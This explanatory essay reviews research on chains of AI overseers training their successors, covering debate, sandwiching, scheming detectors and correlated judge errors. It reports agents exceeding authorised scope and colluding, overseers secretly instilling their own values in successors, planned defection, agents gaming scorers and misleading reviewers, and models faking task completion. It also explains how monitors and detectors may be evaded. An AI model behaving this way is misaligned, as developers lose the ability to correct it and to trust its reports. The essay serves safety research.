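*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* also mentions a real incident from 2026, in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built an unapproved message board and took unauthorized actions to help one another. The incident is evidence that capable agents can work together to exceed their authorized scope, but because these agents were not acting as overseers, it provides little evidence of how often an overseer would do this.

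### What an overseer can pass on

An overseer could also pass a fault to its successor unintentionally. In *Subliminal learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, and it began to prefer owls too. When the model that wrote the numbers was misaligned, the new model picked up some of its misalignment, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

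The trait generally did not carry over when the two models had different origins. A successor built from a new base model might therefore be safer than one made by further training the overseer's own base model. People who inspected the numbers would have found nothing objectionable. Honest intentions don't prevent this kind of transmission, just as they would not have stopped the harmless cues in repeated self-distillation from weakening a model's refusals.

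Text that openly describes AI behaviour can have a large effect as well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 short scenarios.

One scenario makes the model an overseer that has to design its successor's training and has found a way to decide whose goals the successor will adopt. The model can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the model's own values while it appears to follow the developers. The table shows how often each model, before any training as an assistant, chose the misaligned action across all the scenarios.

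| Training text | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI that behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI that behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Those about good behaviour also helped with scenarios they didn't cover, which is some evidence that the effect is broad. The effect also lasted through later training. With a prompt that told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra documents about good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra documents about bad behaviour ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text.

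These figures cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and Tice and colleagues' main results don't report choices about successors separately. Choosing the better of two written answers is much easier than running a successor's training honestly for months. A model could learn from the documents which answers people expect of a good AI and still act differently when it had real control.

Six other language models wrote the nearly 15 million extra documents. In a chain, the overseer could write such documents for its successor. A well-behaved overseer could give its successor a better start than ordinary text would, but a misaligned one could use the same method to pass on its own aims.

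## Ways to test and correct each step

Developers can't tell from an overseer's past record alone whether it will judge its successor well, so they need fresh evidence at each handover. Several kinds of checks could provide such evidence, but they differ in what they require and which mistakes they can catch.

### Questions with known answers

Clymer's test helps with a capability shift because the overseer grades its successor's answers to historical forecasting questions against the recorded answers. The test would expose a successor that was less skilled or more overconfident than it seemed.

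The answers have to stay hidden from the model, which is difficult when it was trained on much of the internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data left 414.

Some other subjects also have answers that don't depend on the overseer's opinion. A computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests. Developers can plant a fault in a program, or train a small model to have a hidden bad behavior, and see whether the overseer finds it. Finding planted faults is closer to an overseer's real job, so it can test a role shift as well. But people can plant only the faults they think of, and, as with the analogous shifts in GENIES, success is weak evidence if the real case is different.

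In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) suggest training a model to predict which new or rare failures will appear in the next generation of AI. Developers could test the model on past generations, giving it only what people knew before each one. But there have been few generations to learn from, and developers would wrongly count a correct prediction as a mistake if nobody noticed the failure at the time.

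### Non-experts with AI help

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test now called sandwiching. It uses a model that knows more about a subject than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, with whatever AI help the developers want to test, and the experts score the result. If the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts would have, that help can make up for at least that gap in capability.

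Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone.

Later experiments tried debate as the form of help. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read, but that this benefit had not carried over to experiments where they had little or no extra information. A successor's advantage over its overseer may often be that it reasons better about the same material, and the evidence for debate is weaker in that case.

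Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, so it can't directly test the later links of a chain. And a scheming model could be helpful in every such test, because sandwiching only measures whether a model's help works when the model is trying to do well, or at least isn't hiding anything.

### A second method kept out of training

Developers can train a model with one method of oversight and check it with another. Jan Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes two ways to do this. Developers could train a model with AI-assisted human feedback, then score its behaviour using a reward model that learned from unassisted human labels through weak-to-strong generalization. Or they could train the model on the reward model's scores, then ask people with AI assistants to look for problems.

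The check would catch a model that had learned to exploit a weakness in the first method, if the second method didn't share that weakness. It could help with both capability and domain shifts. But both methods start from human judgments, so if all the raters prefer reassuring answers, both methods might reward them.

Leike dislikes relying on weak-to-strong generalization alone. He says people would be taking a "leap of faith" where they can't evaluate the work. He expects superhuman models to understand when this is happening, which would make it a natural moment for them to turn on their developers.

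He would rather apply many checks that a model's claims must all pass. Developers could ask separate copies the same question in different words, compare the answer to a large problem with answers to its parts, and look for conflicts between the answers and what they know about the model's inner workings. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or an extremely consistent liar, and a liar would need to be more capable to pass each added check. But models also become more capable along a chain, so the checks would have to get harder at least as fast. Consistency checks are also less good at ruling out honest mistakes, since a model that believes something false may repeat it in every version of the question.

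### What to do with a warning sign

Suppose that developers read the reasoning of one of Clymer's simulated researchers and find that it plans to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when it is time to create a successor. One critic argued that training the model not to have such thoughts would probably make it a better schemer, so the right response is to stop.

Another participant in the discussion suggested using the warning for validation instead. The developers would discard the model, train a new one by a different method, and use the detector only to decide which model to keep. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data and use it to choose between versions of a model. In principle they could still fit the held-back data, but fitting it this way takes far more trial and error than training on it directly.

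As a made-up example of how much this could help, suppose the detector flags 80% of scheming models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and developers keep only models that pass.

| Share of new models that are schemers | Share of schemers among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 96% |

If the developers had instead trained every model until the detector stopped flagging it, and this had only hidden the scheming, the shares of schemers would still be 50%, 90% and 99%. Validation is better in every row, but if nearly all training methods produce schemers, most of the models that pass will be schemers the detector missed.

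Another commenter raised a similar objection, that choosing among methods is like evolution and can find weaknesses in a test, though more slowly than direct training does. The defender of validation replied that rejecting methods picked at random might not exploit the detector's weaknesses at all. The table is based on that kind of random choice, but real researchers would study each failure and adjust their next attempt, so the detector could gradually become less reliable.

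Clymer proposed training a model against one detector, then using another to check whether the scheming was gone. If the model had only learned to fool the first detector, the second might still detect the scheming. The critic replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or lost their ability to detect scheming. The critic conceded that developers could still iterate in some ways, but said they would constantly suspect they were fooling themselves. Clymer agreed that it would be tricky. Experiments could inform the two questions still in dispute, which are how often ordinary training produces schemers and how independent the detectors can be.

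### Training that continues during use

All the checks so far take place before developers rely on a system. Buhl and colleagues instead describe a system that keeps learning while in use, so that its training can cover unfamiliar situations as they arise. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The sketch describes an AI research agent that works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. During the run, two copies of the model debate every answer and action, and the developers regularly update the agent using the results. Before anyone uses the paper, a separately trained checker has to approve it in several debates.

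This limits the damage from a domain shift if no single decision can do much harm:

**possible loss before an update = greatest loss from one decision × decisions between updates**

If one decision could waste at most $1,000 of computing time and the developers update the agent every 100 decisions, the agent could waste up to $100,000 before the next update.

Buhl and colleagues also allow for a scheming agent by treating every mistake as the most harmful one possible. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run and debate keeps its error rate at 1%, so about two of its actions are bad. If it needed ten bad actions to get a dangerously false result past the checker, it couldn't do so in one run. The resets matter because the agent could reach ten if it were able to coordinate its mistakes over five runs.

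The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The debaters have learned to play the game about as well as they can. A model might avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out reliably.
- Dishonest debaters can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find.
- The human judgments used in training don't contain large systematic errors.
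- It takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last assumption is hard to defend if the agent's research determines how developers build a successor they will trust with wide powers. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in such high-stakes settings because the first serious mistake could come before any retraining. They think a carefully confined early system might still do useful alignment research under low-stakes conditions, but they don't think current techniques are enough to make a strong safety case of this kind.

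Continued training can also make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to do the same harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to a system's whole life, which engineers in older safety-critical industries are expected to consider. The debate sketch does cover the time when the agent is in use, but developers would have to revise the argument as the agent changed.

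### Asking for help with unfamiliar cases

An overseer could also notice that a case is unlike those it learned from and ask for help instead of giving a verdict. This mainly protects against domain shifts. It works only if the overseer can tell when it can't judge a case reliably and somebody can answer its question.

Researchers tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, so the AI player couldn't tell whether its goal was the coin or the wall. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did a poor job of noticing changes like moving the coin. It worked better to have the AI ask for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it. An overseer may not get such an obvious signal, since it can quickly reach a confident but wrong verdict on a successor.

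A language model's probabilities give some indication of when its answers might be wrong. Before developers train a model as a chatbot, the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers match how often those answers are right. Chatbot training weakens this match, but the probabilities still help predict which answers are correct. Developers could therefore use them to pick out an overseer's most doubtful verdicts for review, but not to guarantee a particular error rate.

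AI agents can be more cautious without becoming much less helpful. Researchers told agents in their instructions that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. The agents' safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

An AI that asks a mentor for help can provably avoid catastrophe, come to perform as well as the mentor, and ask less and less often. But a chain may not have a suitable mentor. In the video-game experiments, the researchers trained the mentor on the new levels, whereas nobody has equivalent experience with a successor more capable than any earlier system. A misaligned overseer might also recognise a problem and choose not to ask for help.

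### Several overseers with the same blind spots

Developers could have several overseers vote, in case one misses a flaw. This could help with any of the shifts if the overseers make different mistakes. RAVEN, the method for learning which of several supervisors to follow, has the same requirement.

Checking for different mistakes takes some care, because two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time. One measure of similarity counts only the agreement beyond this:

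**similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

If the two models' results in fact match 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* so that it distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

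Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. If that trend continued, later overseers in a chain would be worse at catching one another's errors, while people also became less able to help. The study used multiple-choice questions and didn't establish what caused the similarity.

They also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment and found that students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors. This is a problem for a chain in which each system learns from the one before, because a successor that closely resembles its overseer may learn less from it and receive a more generous assessment.

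Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

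**effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)**

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable minority views. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes on RewardBench, a test of choosing between chatbot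 answers.

Cleverer ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. This is because averaging can cancel mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that they all make, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains.

Other attempts to add variety have had limited success. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that two judges trained from the same model with different random starting points had more closely correlated errors than judges built on different models. The second copy was worth only 0.11 of an independent vote. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two judges of another kind and found that their errors were also correlated with those of language models.

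People may be less likely than another AI model to repeat an AI judge's mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three AI models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Developers could therefore benefit more from having a few people check a random sample of verdicts than from adding several more AI judges, as long as people can still understand the work.

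Removing judges can sometimes help as well. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the majority of judges was wrong on 319 RewardBench questions, and leaving out one group of similar judges corrected the majority's answer on 150 of them. But the researchers knew the right answers, and a developer who didn't might leave out the group that was right.

### Adding up the evidence

Developers would probably combine these checks, and someone would then have to interpret the results together. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming successor. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but could miss it one time in ten if they share a blind spot. In that case, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, even though each test worked as described.

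In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider this one of the main ways automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI is scheming. They argue that the final safety assessment depends on judgments that people make unreliably, such as how far test results from a small model apply to a large one. In a chain, the assessment has to cover both whether the successor is scheming and whether people could evaluate the successor's research well enough to judge the system after it.

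Research done by AI may also contain mistakes that are unusually hard to spot, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors may not resemble human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer might not think to look for this, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it.

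Scientists have often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on the same process, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Even if there is a basin of good deference like the one Redwood Research describes, the dangerous system might not let anyone correct the error.

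This argument applies more strongly to the final decision than to the research leading up to it. Developers can still correct mistakes on small models and in confined trials, where failure isn't catastrophic, but it is hard to know whether what they learn there still applies at the next link.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

Chen and colleagues tested how much of this work AI can already do when success is easy to measure. They had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known alignment failures in other models. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get around safety training.

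The models being repaired were small, with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and shared the result. They couldn't use test questions or train on answers from a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Each benchmark's score resembled PGR. It was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new training closed. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

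For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and talks to another to draw out bad behaviour. The repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. But training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized.

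This was a reasonable version of checking with a method not used in training. The results on the unseen benchmark helped determine which method was audited with Petri, but nobody used the Petri results to choose anything. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both ran and scored the audits, came from the same model family as the researchers and might have shared their blind spots.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as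 agents that chose their own.

The repairs may have had harmful side effects that the tests were too coarse to establish. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the study's reported methods came from these 39 attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases, so the true number could be higher if it judged what was acceptable the same way the agents did. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper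 with the scoring.

### An older model trains a newer one

Another experiment more closely resembled one link in a chain of overseers. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on an index that combines many measures of capability. The early version had received some training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

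In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the newer model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is evidence that a current model can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least when people have already decided which failures to look for.

This result is weaker evidence than the results on small models, because Sonnet 5 worked directly to improve the Petri score, which made Petri part of the training process and no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could teach the model new bad habits. The capability gap was also small, so the result can't show how the method would work over a larger one.

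Auditing a newer model takes more judgment than improving a known score. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI auditor has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to make a test realistic and how to interpret what the other model does. Current models aren't reliable enough for people to accept these decisions without checking them. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on programming tasks that can't be completed honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

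An auditor could also miss a problem because nobody has built a test for it. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too rare or minor in today's models to attract attention, but could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Without a test, automated researchers would have no score to improve and no sign that anything needed fixing.
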